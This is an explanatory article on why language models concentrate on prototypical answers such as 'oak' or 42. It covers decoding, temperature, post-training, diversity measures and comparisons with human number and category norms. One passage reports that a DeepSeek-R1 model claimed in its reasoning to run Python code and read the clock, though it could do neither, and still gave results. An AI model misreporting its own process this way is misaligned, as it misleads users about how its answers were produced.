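# Why language models fall back on prototypical answers, and what this means for simulated agents

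## What is a prototypical answer, and how is it measured?

A large language model, the program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to a prompt. Even when a prompt has hundreds of equally good replies, a model tends to give the same one nearly every time. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and the model returned 42 in 78% of the calls. When the range was 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of them. When 42 was forbidden, the model never gave it but still favored one number, returning 37 in 52% of its answers.

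A prototypical answer is the one a model gives most of the time when many answers would do, such as "oak" for a tree or 42 for a number. Oak is fine for a single user who wants the name of a tree. Repeating it becomes a problem when someone treats a thousand answers as coming from a thousand different people, or as a varied set of examples for training or testing another system.

### How a model arrives at an answer

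A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the next step, called decoding, ordinary software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until the software draws a token that ends the reply.

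Jang and colleagues explain that decoding samples at random from probabilities set by the model. If the model gives "oak" a probability of 0.95, even flawless sampling will return "oak" about 95 times in 100.

The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, times the probability that the model stops after the last one. Ansari (2026) explains in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* why the stopping probability is needed. If a model writes 17 as "1" and then "7", the probability of writing "1" includes the cases where it goes on to write 17. Without the stopping probability, the answers 1 and 17 would overlap, and their probabilities couldn't be meaningfully compared.

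Users can sometimes adjust the draw through a setting called temperature. The formula divides every token's score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likeliest tokens until, near 0, the model almost always picks the most probable one. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a limit such as 0.95 and discards the rest, so it can only narrow the choice.

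The temperature setting doesn't go high enough to fix repetitive answers. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and found that the scores of the two tokens were more than 14 units apart. A 70/30 split corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Reducing the gap to that size would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows a maximum of 2.

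Many users cannot go even that far. AWS's *Request and Response*, a documentation page for Claude models on Amazon's cloud, gives a temperature range of 0 to 1, so users can sharpen the probabilities but not flatten them. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting altogether. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that rejects every temperature except the default of 1. And when Parikh requested temperature 0, which should remove nearly all variation, 47 of the 105 model services returned answers as varied as before. The temperature a researcher reports is therefore sometimes not the one the service applied.

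### Base models and post-training

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to give high probability to each next token in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents. It may well follow a question with more questions, since many documents do that.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns to predict text, but the text is now example replies to example requests. In preference tuning, people or automated graders choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate model to predict these choices, then tune the assistant to produce replies that this model scores highly. Direct preference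 optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the pairs directly, without a separate model to predict the choices.

Many developers add a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely.

### Measuring how narrow the answers are

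The answer distribution for a prompt is the set of possible answers and the probability the model assigns to each. The most probable answer is called the mode, or modal answer. Its share of the probability is the simplest measure of concentration, but it doesn't show how the rest is divided among other answers. If a model asked to name a tree gives "oak" a probability of 95%, the other 5% could belong to one other tree or be spread over fifty.

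Entropy takes in the whole distribution. For a distribution $p$ over answers $x$,

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log p(x)$$

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log N$, when $N$ answers are equally likely. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how well models reflect varied human views, recommends that studies state the base they use.

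Total variation distance compares two distributions, $p$ and $q$:

$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. The share of any answer, or group of answers, differs between the two distributions by at most this distance.

Suppose a model, asked for a random number from 1 to 5, gives 3 with probability 0.8 and each of the other four numbers with probability 0.05. A uniform distribution would give each number 0.2. The number 3 is over by 0.6 and the others are under by 0.15 each, so the distance is ½ × (0.6 + 4 × 0.15) = 0.6. Put differently, 60% of the model's answers would have to change for the distribution to become uniform. The entropy is 1.12 bits (0.78 nats), against a maximum of 2.32 bits. If each number is a single token, temperature changes the picture like this:

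| Temperature | Probability of 3 | Probability of each other number | Entropy (bits) | Distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.004 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 2.00 | 0.30 |

The maximum distance from uniform is $1 - 1/N$, here 0.8, because even a model that always says 3 overlaps with the uniform distribution on that answer. Ansari divides by this maximum when comparing ranges of different sizes. The invented model above is at three quarters of the maximum, and GPT-4o is even further from uniform. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a uniform draw from 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 94.3% of calls, a distance of 0.743.

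Entropy measures how spread out a model's answers are but not which answers it favours, so two models can have the same entropy and still be far apart. If a second model favours 2 exactly as strongly as the first favours 3, both have an entropy of 1.12 bits and are 0.6 from uniform, but they are 0.75 from each other.

A small distance can also hide the loss of a rare answer. Suppose 50% of people answer "yes" to a survey question, 45% "no" and 5% "it depends". A model that gives these answers 50%, 50% and 0% of the time is 0.05 away from the human distribution, and so is a model that gives them 55%, 41% and 4% of the time. Only the first model never answers "it depends". *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore recommends reporting the rare but credible answers separately.

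Most commercial services do not reveal the full distribution of a model's answers, so researchers estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Small samples look uneven even when the source is uniform, just as a die rolled six times rarely shows every face. A fair test therefore compares the model's answers with uniform samples of the same size.

Measured variety also depends on whether each answer comes from a fresh conversation. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tests 11 models both through separate calls and through many draws in one reply. Within one reply, a model can balance new answers against earlier ones, which it can't do across separate calls. In Jang and colleagues' tests on five target distributions, GPT-4o's average distance from the target was 0.52 over separate calls and only 0.03 when it wrote out a list of 20. Testing a model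 with lists will therefore badly overestimate its variety when it is deployed in separate calls.

### Too narrow compared with what?

A distance needs something to be distant from, and the right comparison depends on what the answers are for.

If the prompt asks for randomness, the standard is the uniform distribution. Żatuchin (2026, *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*) asked six current systems for six different numbers from 1 to 49, 200 times each. There are 13,983,816 possible tickets, so the chance of at least one repeat in 200 fair draws is about 1 in 700. Each system gave its most common ticket in 22.5% to 68% of its answers. The answers still varied from run to run, so a casual user could easily mistake them for random. The prompt's wording also affected the results. The most common ticket from xAI's Grok 4.5 rose from 8% to 72% of answers when the prompt contained the word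 "lottery".

When a model stands in for people, its answers should be compared with the spread of those people's answers, which is not uniform. Ansari cites pooled psychology experiments in which 1,770 respondents were asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and 28.4% chose 7. A perfect random-number generator would give 7 only 10% of the time, so despite being a good source of randomness, it would simulate these respondents poorly, with a distance of at least 0.184 from their distribution of answers.

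Models whose answers vary more do not necessarily answer more like people. When asked to name a country, 66% of the Americans in Parikh's comparison data named the United States, while the models almost never did, instead naming Japan, France, Canada and others. Matching the human average is not enough either. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict human behaviour, found that leading general-purpose models came close to the human mean but reproduced only 0.53 to 0.70 of the human standard deviation.

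If the model generates data about the world, the standard is how often things occur in the world. This differs from how often people mention them, since people don't name trees in proportion to how many are growing. It is also the hardest standard to pin down. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six models 30 times each to create a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. That result could be compared with women's share of actual US chief executives (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%), or an equal split (50%).

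All six models overshoot every one of these figures, but a model that produced 50% women would be right by two of them and far off by the third. Zheng and colleagues argue that the workforce figure is the right target only when the declared purpose is to reproduce the workforce. For invented characters, they use the resident population. This choice is defensible, but it rests on a moral premise about whose representation counts, which model output cannot confirm.

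Official figures can disagree even when the purpose is settled. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million synthetic Korean personas with government statistics on age, sex and province. The distance was 1.81 percentage points from the resident register of April 2026 and 0.56 from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Both distances are small, but the first is about three times the second for the same personas.

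### Repetition, agreement and two kinds of collapse

"Models all say the same thing" can mean that one model repeats itself or that different models agree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 models, calls these intra-model repetition and inter-model homogeneity. A model can often repeat itself but rarely agree with another, as the example of picking a number from 1 to 5 shows. Two draws from the model that favours 3 match 65% of the time, but a draw from that model matches a draw from the one that favours 2 less than 9% of the time, which is below the 20% expected from two uniform sources.

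Real models often agree. In Żatuchin's test, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5 chose the same ticket most often: 7, 14, 23, 31, 42, 48. Żatuchin did not rule out that some services were replaying stored replies. That would inflate repetition within a system, but it would not by itself explain why models from two rival companies chose the same combination out of nearly 14 million.

Agreement is harder to establish for longer text because exact matches are rare. Researchers instead score similarity, for example by counting shared words or comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) criticises applying one such measure to every task. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) raise a more damaging problem in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. *Artificial Hivemind*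 compared replies to the same prompt with replies to unrelated prompts, but any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Under a stricter comparison, much of the measured similarity disappears, although some remains. The evidence from one-word answers and numbers is firmer because researchers can check whether two answers match exactly.

Mode collapse is the concentration of one model's answers on one or a few modes. Model collapse is a process in which developers train each new model on the output of the previous one, and rare content drops out over the generations. Mode collapse can occur without this repeated training. Researchers do not always keep the two terms separate. *Position* (2025), which examined 28 publications on model collapse, found several competing definitions, including the loss of rare data and a version that some researchers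 call "mode collapse". According to the studies that *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) reviews, developers can prevent complete model collapse by keeping the original human data in the training pool as synthetic data accumulates.

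## Do models pick numbers the way people do?

People are also bad at choosing numbers at random. In 1976 the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked 558 passers-by for "the first number that comes to mind between 0 and 9". Ansari cites the combined data from this study and three earlier ones, in which 28.4% of 1,770 respondents said 7.

Human habits explain only some of what language models do with numbers. A model that answers 7 might be copying a human habit, because it learned from text that people wrote.

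### Why people say 7

Kubovy and Psotka tested whether people choose 7 because it is special in many cultures, as in the seven days of the week and the seven deadly sins. The preference weakened when they changed the question, which would be surprising if people were fond of 7 itself. Leslie, who describes the experiments in a newsletter, reports that only 17% of people chose 7 when the range was 6 to 15. The share was about the same when the experimenter asked for a number from 0 to 9 and casually added "like 7". Both shares are still above the 10% expected if people chose evenly among the ten numbers. The preference also varied with the tens digit. When asked for a number in the twenties, 27.7% of 166 people chose 27, but only 15.5% of 139 people chose 77 when asked for one in the seventies.

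Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people deliberately look for an answer that will seem spontaneous. Repeating a number the experimenter has just mentioned does not seem spontaneous, and 77 looks trite. For single digits, they suggested that people arrive at 7 by eliminating the others: 0 and 1 are at the end of the range; 5 is in the middle; 2, 4, 6 and 8 are even; and 3, 6 and 9 are multiples of 3.

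Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, turned this suggestion into a calculation. A random process is equally likely to produce any of the ten digits, but some digits are better evidence than others that the process was random, because few simple rules would have produced them. The score for a digit $x$ compares the two possibilities:

$$\text{random}(x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid \text{random})}{P(x \mid \text{regular})}$$

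The top of the fraction is 1/10 for every digit. To calculate the bottom, Griffiths and Tenenbaum listed rules that a person might follow, such as naming an even number, a multiple of 3, a power of 2 or an endpoint. They assumed that each rule gives equal probability to the digits that satisfy it. The digit 6 gets 1/5 from the even numbers, 1/3 from the multiples of 3 and 1/10 from a rule that allows any digit, or 0.63 in total. The digit 7 gets only the 1/10 from that last rule. Since all the rules have equal weight, a rule-following process is about six times as likely to produce 6 as 7, which makes 7 much better evidence of a random choice.

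These scores put the ten digits in almost exactly the order of their popularity, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This match is less impressive than it sounds, because Griffiths and Tenenbaum took their rules partly from Kubovy and Psotka's explanation of the same data.

The preference for 7 also isn't universal. In *A short note on number preference*, Gauvrit and Delahaye (2011) cite studies in which people in Nigeria preferred 9 to 7 and people in Turkey preferred 3. They suggest that people may generally avoid numbers with obvious properties, but that culture affects which properties seem obvious.

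For larger ranges, the human evidence consists mostly of informal polls. The blogger telescoper (2018), in *What happens if you ask people to pick a number ‘at random’*, reports a poll of 6,750 people whose favourites from 1 to 100 were 69, 77 and 7. Veritasium asked 200,000 people for its YouTube video *Why Do People Frequently Choose the Number 37?* (2024), and Upworthy's *Pick a random number between 100* lists 7, 73, 77 and 37 as the most common answers. People probably chose 69 as a joke, but all the other favourites contain a 7. For 1 to 20, Discover's *The Power of...7 ?* reports a small reader survey in which 7 and 17 were equally popular.

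### Random sequences

Psychologists have also asked people for long random sequences of numbers, letters or coin tosses. Wagenaar's *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (1972) reviewed 15 such experiments. Nearly all the experimenters found systematic departures from chance, and most found that people alternated too much, for example by writing tails too often after heads. According to Griffiths and Tenenbaum, people choosing between two options switch about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin.

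Only one experimenter in the review, Ross, thought his subjects were good at the task. They had to stamp X or O on cards. Wagenaar suspected they got bored and kept using the stamp already in their hand, which would have cancelled out the usual tendency to switch.

People do not switch as often as they can, though. In 1937 an American radio programme had psychics "transmit" sequences of five symbols, and over 20,000 listeners wrote down what they thought they received. Their answers had nothing to do with the transmissions, but they strongly preferred some sequences to others. Griffiths and Tenenbaum reproduced most of these preferences with a version of their randomness score. The exception was perfect alternation. The score predicted it would be popular, but listeners avoided it, presumably because it looks like a pattern.

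Psychologists disagree about the cause of these habits. Alan Baddeley proposed in 1966 that people can generate only so much information per second, so their sequences become more stereotyped as the pace increases. Another possibility is that people have the wrong idea of what randomness looks like, in which case they should also fail to recognise random sequences. Wagenaar found mixed evidence for this. Baddeley's subjects could pick out the random sequences, but subjects in three other studies could not, and they tended to mistake sequences that switched too often for random ones. *The role of the working memory storage component* cites more recent evidence that also points to a mistaken idea of randomness. In those experiments, people judged coin tosses that switched 60% to 70% of the time to be more random than tosses that switched half the time.

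When people try to choose randomly from more than two options, they tend to cycle through them too quickly, returning to the number they have left out for longest. Angelike and Musch (2025), in *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, analysed sequences from 830 people who each chose 200 numbers from 1 to 9. Their formula uses how long ago the person last chose each candidate number, whether it would repeat the previous number, and how far it is from the previous number. It correctly predicted the next choice 26% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

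When people produce a sequence of numbers, however, they use small and large ones almost equally. Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014), in *Not all numbers are equal*, found that adults who produced 100 numbers from 1 to 10 chose an average of 51.3 from the lower half, and used 1, 2 and 3 especially often. When each person gives only one number, the answers cluster on 7. Jang and colleagues found a similar contrast in GPT-4o, whose answers were far more evenly spread within one list than across separate calls.

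An early comparison of a chatbot with people used sequences, which made the chatbot look better than it would have on single choices. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, collected 10,000 sequences of random digits from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and compared them with those of 37 people in an earlier study. Each digit made up between 9.9% and 10.3% of the model's output, which is very close to the ideal 10%. The order of the digits was another matter:

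| Neighbouring digits | Chance | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same digit twice | 10% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| One step up, such as 3 then 4 | 9% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
| One step down, such as 4 then 3 | 9% | 16.9% | 7.8% |

People repeat digits too rarely, and GPT-3.5 hardly repeated them at all. People also count up and down too often, while the model did so less often than expected by chance. Harrison describes the model as better than people at avoiding patterns, but almost never repeating a digit is itself a pattern, because anyone guessing the next digit can rule out the previous one with little risk.

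### Computing the probability of every number

Single choices are a cleaner test because the model has no earlier answers to balance. But a few hundred calls give only a rough picture of how it treats each number from 1 to 100. Ansari avoids this problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that a researcher can read off the probabilities directly. The probability of a number $n$ is a sum over its spellings:

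$$P(n) = \sum_{s \in S(n)} P(s)\,P(\text{end} \mid s)$$

$S(n)$ contains two spellings of the number, with and without a space before it, because most models treat them as different tokens. $P(s)$ is the probability that the model writes the spelling $s$, and the last factor is the probability that it then stops, which distinguishes the answer 1 from the first digit of 17.

The sum of $P(n)$ over the whole range is the probability that the model replies with a bare number. Ansari divides each $P(n)$ by this sum before comparing the numbers, and excludes models whose sum is below 10%. Without this cutoff, the base version of Mistral 7B would have looked like the most uniform model in the study, although it gave a bare number only 2.7% of the time.

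As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 replies from one small model and counted the answers. The most common number made up 58.7% of the valid answers, close to the computed 57.9%.

The main comparison covers 15 models before post-training (base) and after it (tuned), using five number ranges from 1–5 to 1–100. All are small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). A base model may not treat a request as something to answer, so Ansari first showed it two example questions with the answers 4 and 9. The tuned models saw no examples, but their replies already began with "Answer: ", so the number came next in both cases. The examples may encourage varied answers, though, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

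All 15 models became less uniform after post-training. These are six of them, asked for a number from 1 to 30, where the greatest possible distance from uniform is 0.967:

| Model | Distance before | Distance after | Favourite before | Favourite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
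| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The tuned version of Gemma 3 4B gives 17 a probability of 0.9996, while its base version gives it slightly less than an equal share. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B favours 17, but the tuned version puts 99.3% of its probability on 15 and almost never returns 17. Post-training raised the probability of 17 in ten of the 15 models and lowered it in five. It reliably concentrates a model's answers, but the number they concentrate on varies between models and is hard to predict from the base model's favourite.

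Decoding explains little of this. When Ansari applied top-p sampling at 0.95, the answers typically moved only 0.035 further from uniform. The models' small size probably doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o, a commercial model, favored 42 just as strongly in Jang and colleagues' test.

### Other languages and written reasoning

In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) sampled answers from six models, including commercial ones, in seven languages. The study used three number ranges and six temperatures, for a total of 75,600 calls. The models usually picked 3 from the range 1 to 5 and 7 from the range 1 to 10.

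Changing the language could change which number a model favoured and how often it chose that number. At a temperature of 2, Google's Gemini 2.0 chose 7 from 1 to 10 every time in English, but only 54% of the time in Spanish and 34% in Japanese. Llama 3.1 favoured 8 in both Chinese and Russian. The Chinese result could reflect human culture, since Gauvrit and Delahaye mention that lottery players in Taiwan prefer 8 to 7, but that would not explain the Russian result, and Coronado-Blázquez did not compare the models' answers with those of people who speak each language.

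One of the models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before answering, sometimes for several minutes. In over 60% of cases, this reasoning included a proposal to call a random-number function in Python. The model couldn't run code, but in many cases it reported a result anyway. Other methods included imaginary coin flips, the current time (which it had no access to) and a made-up birthday. It could go through as many as 40 candidates before giving one answer, which often differed from the final number in its reasoning. Coronado-Blázquez still found its answers only slightly more varied than those of Mistral, a model half the size that answers without written reasoning.

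### Which habits match

The details don't support Coronado-Blázquez's sweeping conclusion that models are "nothing but reproducing our own human cognitive biases". The table below gives the most common favourite at each range in Ansari's study, with the number of tests in which it came first. There are more tests of tuned models because Ansari ran those models both with and without the "Answer: " opening.

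| Range | People | Base models (16 tests) | Tuned models (33 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | no comparable data | 3 (13) | 3 (30) |
| 1 to 10 | 7 | 7 (11) | 7 (28) |
| 1 to 20 | 7 and 17 | 15 (5) | 14 (12) |
| 1 to 30 | no comparable data | 17 (6) | 17 (14) |
| 1 to 100 | 7, 37, 69, 73, 77 | 50 (4) | 42 (13) |

The match between models and people is well supported for 1 to 10. Kubovy and Psotka used the range 0 to 9, but Coronado-Blázquez also cites a poll of about 9,000 American students, who strongly preferred 7 when choosing from 1 to 10. For 1 to 5, Coronado-Blázquez cites Towse and colleagues as evidence that people favour 3 or 4. However, Towse and colleagues analysed long sequences over wider ranges, so their results don't show what people say when asked once for a number from 1 to 5.

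When the range extends above 10, the tuned models no longer share a clear favourite, and their most common choice differs from people's. From 1 to 20, 17 came first in only two of the 33 tests. From 1 to 100, people in the polls often pick numbers containing a 7, while the tuned models' most common favourite is 42. Coronado-Blázquez attributes its appeal to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the comic novel in which 42 is the answer to the meaning of life. The models' and people's choices do overlap somewhat, since 73 came second in Ansari's tests and both 37 and 73 were among the favourites in Coronado-Blázquez's.

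Models and people seem closer in what they avoid. Kubovy and Psotka thought that people rule out the ends of the range. In Ansari's tests, base models return the first and last numbers only 30% to 60% as often as the average number in between, and tuned models almost never return them. Avoiding the ends also counts against the idea that models simply repeat the numbers they have seen most often. Coronado-Blázquez points out that 1 should be the most common number in text, yet the models rarely chose it.

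Ansari treats avoiding round numbers as a habit that has not been shown in people. Base models give multiples of 10 roughly their fair share. Tuned models give them 12% of their fair share when choosing from 1 to 20, 6% from 1 to 30, and practically none from 1 to 100. Kubovy and Psotka do not mention such a habit in people, but their experiments could hardly have revealed it, because the only multiple of 10 in the ranges 0–9, 20–29 and 70–79 is also an endpoint. Coronado-Blázquez reports that multiples of 10 were the least popular answers in Veritasium's survey of choices from 1 to 100. People may well avoid round numbers too, although a survey of people who watch science videos is weak evidence.

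It is also less certain that the tuned models avoid round numbers. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one or two favourites leaves almost none for the rest, so any small group of numbers that happens not to include a favourite will look avoided. This is not a serious problem for endpoints, because the typical tuned model in Ansari's study still spreads some probability over other numbers, yet for ranges of 10 or more it gives each endpoint less than a ten-thousandth of what it gives the average number in between. But there are only nine multiples of 10 between 1 and 100, and a model's few favourites could easily miss them all by chance. Numbers ending in 5 are favoured more often than multiples of 10. For 1 to 30, four of the 15 tuned models in the main comparison favoured 15 or 25.

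Ansari compares odd and even numbers after excluding the favourite, the endpoints and the multiples of 5. From 1 to 100, the typical tuned model gives an odd number about twice the probability of an even one, and odd numbers are more probable in 27 of the 33 tests. This agrees with Kubovy and Psotka's process of elimination. The tendency is much weaker from 1 to 20 and 1 to 30, where even numbers are more probable in 12 tests.

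People are said to avoid 5 because it is the traditional midpoint, but the models' favourite from 1 to 5 is 3, the exact middle. At larger ranges, the tuned models pick middle numbers about as often as any others. It is unclear whether they avoid multiples of 3, as people are also said to do. After Ansari's exclusions, the only odd numbers up to 30 that are not prime are 9, 21 and 27, all multiples of 3, so avoiding multiples of 3 looks the same as preferring primes.

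### One model compared with a crowd

Even when models and people share a favourite number, they choose it at very different rates. Leslie reports a test by Springboards, an AI advertising consultancy, which asked three assistants 100 times each for a random number from 1 to 10. GPT chose 7 in 92 of its answers, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100.

Kubovy and Psotka got their figure of 28.4% by asking many people once each, so it measures how people differ from one another, not whether the same person would say 7 again the next day. Repeated calls to a model measure how much one system varies. To stand in for the 1,770 respondents, the model would have to reproduce the differences between them, and a model that always picks 7 leaves out the 71.6% who gave a different answer.

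Its total variation distance from the human answers would therefore be 0.716. A fair ten-sided die would be a better substitute for people. As long as 7 is the most popular human answer, the die's distance can't be more than 0.6, no matter how people divide their other choices.

In Griffiths and Tenenbaum's calculation, 7 has the highest score, so someone who always gave the highest-scoring digit would always say 7. People as a group also choose lower-scoring digits, but less often. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, a tuned model looks like someone who always gives the highest-scoring number. If that were the only difference, a high enough temperature could in principle bring the model closer to people, since it evens out the probabilities of single-token answers without changing their order. That would not be enough for 1 to 20, because tuned models most often rank 14 first, while people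 in the one small survey preferred 7 and 17.

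## Do models name the same examples that people think of first?

People avoid answers that seem too obvious when they have to pick a random number, but they have no reason to when they have to name a tree, so they usually say the first one that comes to mind. Psychologists have collected such first answers since the 1960s, so the human data to compare models with are better for categories than for numbers, where we have only informal polls.

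### How people think of examples

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of its category each item was. People largely agreed that a robin, for instance, is a very good example of a bird and a penguin is a poor one. The ratings also predicted how quickly people could confirm that an item belonged to its category. With Carolyn Mervis, Rosch found that the best examples, which psychologists call prototypes, share the most features with other members of the category.

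Category-production norms show which examples people think of by themselves, whereas typicality ratings show how people judge examples that an experimenter has chosen. To collect the norms, an experimenter names a category, participants list as many examples as they can, and the experimenter records their answers in order. William Battig and William Montague published norms for 56 categories in 1969, and James Van Overschelde, Katherine Rawson and John Dunlosky published an updated and expanded version in 2004.

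The two measures can disagree. For example, everyone knows what a chicken is, but few people consider it a good example of a bird. The most useful figure for a comparison with models is the share of participants who named each example first, because it is the closest to asking many people for a single answer.

### The one-word census

Parikh's census collected single answers from 105 models, released over five years by more than twenty developers. Of the 96 prompts, 95 name a category ("Name a tree. Reply with one word only.") and one is just "Pick a word". Nearly every model answered each prompt eight times, in separate conversations and at a requested temperature of 1. Software then reduced each reply to a single lower-case word and merged plurals and spelling variants, so that answers could be compared by exact match.

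In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. "Sahara" accounted for 99% of the deserts, "quartz" for 98% of the minerals and "Everest" for 96% of the mountains. These are famous examples of their kind, but "oak" and "hammer" also reached 95%, though neither is the largest or best-known of its kind. In the median category, the top answer made up 58%. Answers varied most for virtues, where "honesty" led with only 23%. "Pick a word" allows any English word, yet 46% of the answers were "serendipity", followed by "apple" with 5%.

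The top answer had a higher average share among the 87 models from the larger developers (64%) than among the other 18 (56%), so small or obscure models don't explain the pattern. The pattern also held when Parikh removed the instruction to reply with one word and read the first answer in each reply. "Oak" still made up 95% of the trees, although "rose" fell from 93% to 85% of the flowers. The instruction mattered more for people's names. Models mostly said Picasso when asked for a painter in one word, but the most common answer in free replies was Vincent van Gogh.

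When models don't give the top answer, they tend to give the same alternative. Of the inventors named other than Edison, 95% were Tesla. Of the condiments other than ketchup, 91% were mustard, and of the fruits other than apple, 77% were mango. Because each model answers eight times, a single model that repeats an unusual answer can add eight identical answers to these figures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, both answered mango every time. But mango came up roughly 110 times, so at least a dozen models must have given it.

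To compare individual models, Parikh calculates how unexpected each answer is, given what all the other models said. This score is called surprisal, and for an answer $a$ it is

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

Here $n(a)$ is the number of times the other models gave that answer, $N$ is the total number of their answers, and $V$ is the number of different answers in the category. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would have an infinite score. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers in the tree category, 790 of them "oak", and the category had ten different answers. "Oak" would score $-\log_2(791/842)$, or 0.09 bits, while a tree that no other model named would score 9.7 bits.

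A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. Each additional bit means its answers are, on average, half as probable among the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, at 1.00. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30, and 32% of its answers were given by no other model. Unusual answers aren't always good, though. In a sample of 22, 15 were valid, such as "chrysanthemum", and most of the rest did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

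A model can have a high score because the answers it gives most often are unusual or because its answers vary from run to run. Claude Fable 5 is an example of the first kind, and it named gouda as a cheese all eight times. WizardLM-2, an older open-weight model, usually gives ordinary answers but varies a lot. Its score fell from 3.04 at a temperature of 1 to 0.94 at a temperature of 0, the lowest of any model in that test, so running it at a low temperature removes nearly all of its variety. Closely related models can also differ a great deal. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, but v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and v3.2 did so in only 7.

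Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the census, this made their answers more conventional. For the 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off, average surprisal was 2.10 without reasoning and 1.54 with the default settings, which makes the default answers about one and a half times as probable. Answers were more conventional with the default settings for 22 of the 25 models. Reasoning could in principle make answers more varied, since a model might identify oak as the obvious choice and pick something else. Coronado-Blázquez's results for random numbers pointed slightly in that direction, but that study compared a reasoning model with a different model, whereas Parikh compared each model with itself.

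It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike over time. Within the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, newer releases tend to give more conventional answers than older ones. Claude models also became more conventional until Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but several later ones are less so, including Sonnet 5.5, which scored 1.98. Across six major families, the overall trend towards conformity is weak, and it is no longer statistically significant when models are compared only with others of similar size.

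### The same categories answered by people

Twenty of the categories also appear in the Van Overschelde norms. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's first answers in 18 of them:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top answer, average of 20 categories | 36% | 69% |
| Number of answers with a share above 5%, average | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| "Oak" for a tree | 31% | 95% |
| "Orange" for a fruit | 14% | 0.4% |
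| "Tomato" for a vegetable | 11% | 0.2% |
| "Doctor" for an occupation | 33% | 32% |
| "United States" for a country | 66% | 0.2% |

The difference for "oak" alone means that the total variation distance between the two distributions of trees is at least 0.64. Models also leave out some answers that many people give, such as "tomato" for vegetables and "orange" for fruits. Tomatoes are botanically fruits, which may explain the first omission, but there is no similar explanation for the second. When models don't answer "apple" for fruits, they mostly answer "mango".

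Country is the only category where people were clearly more concentrated, since occupation is practically a tie. Most participants named the country they lived in, and a model has no home country. The human distribution also depends on who is answering. Students in Japan would presumably not say "United States" 66% of the time, so a model with one fixed set of answers could not match students in both countries.

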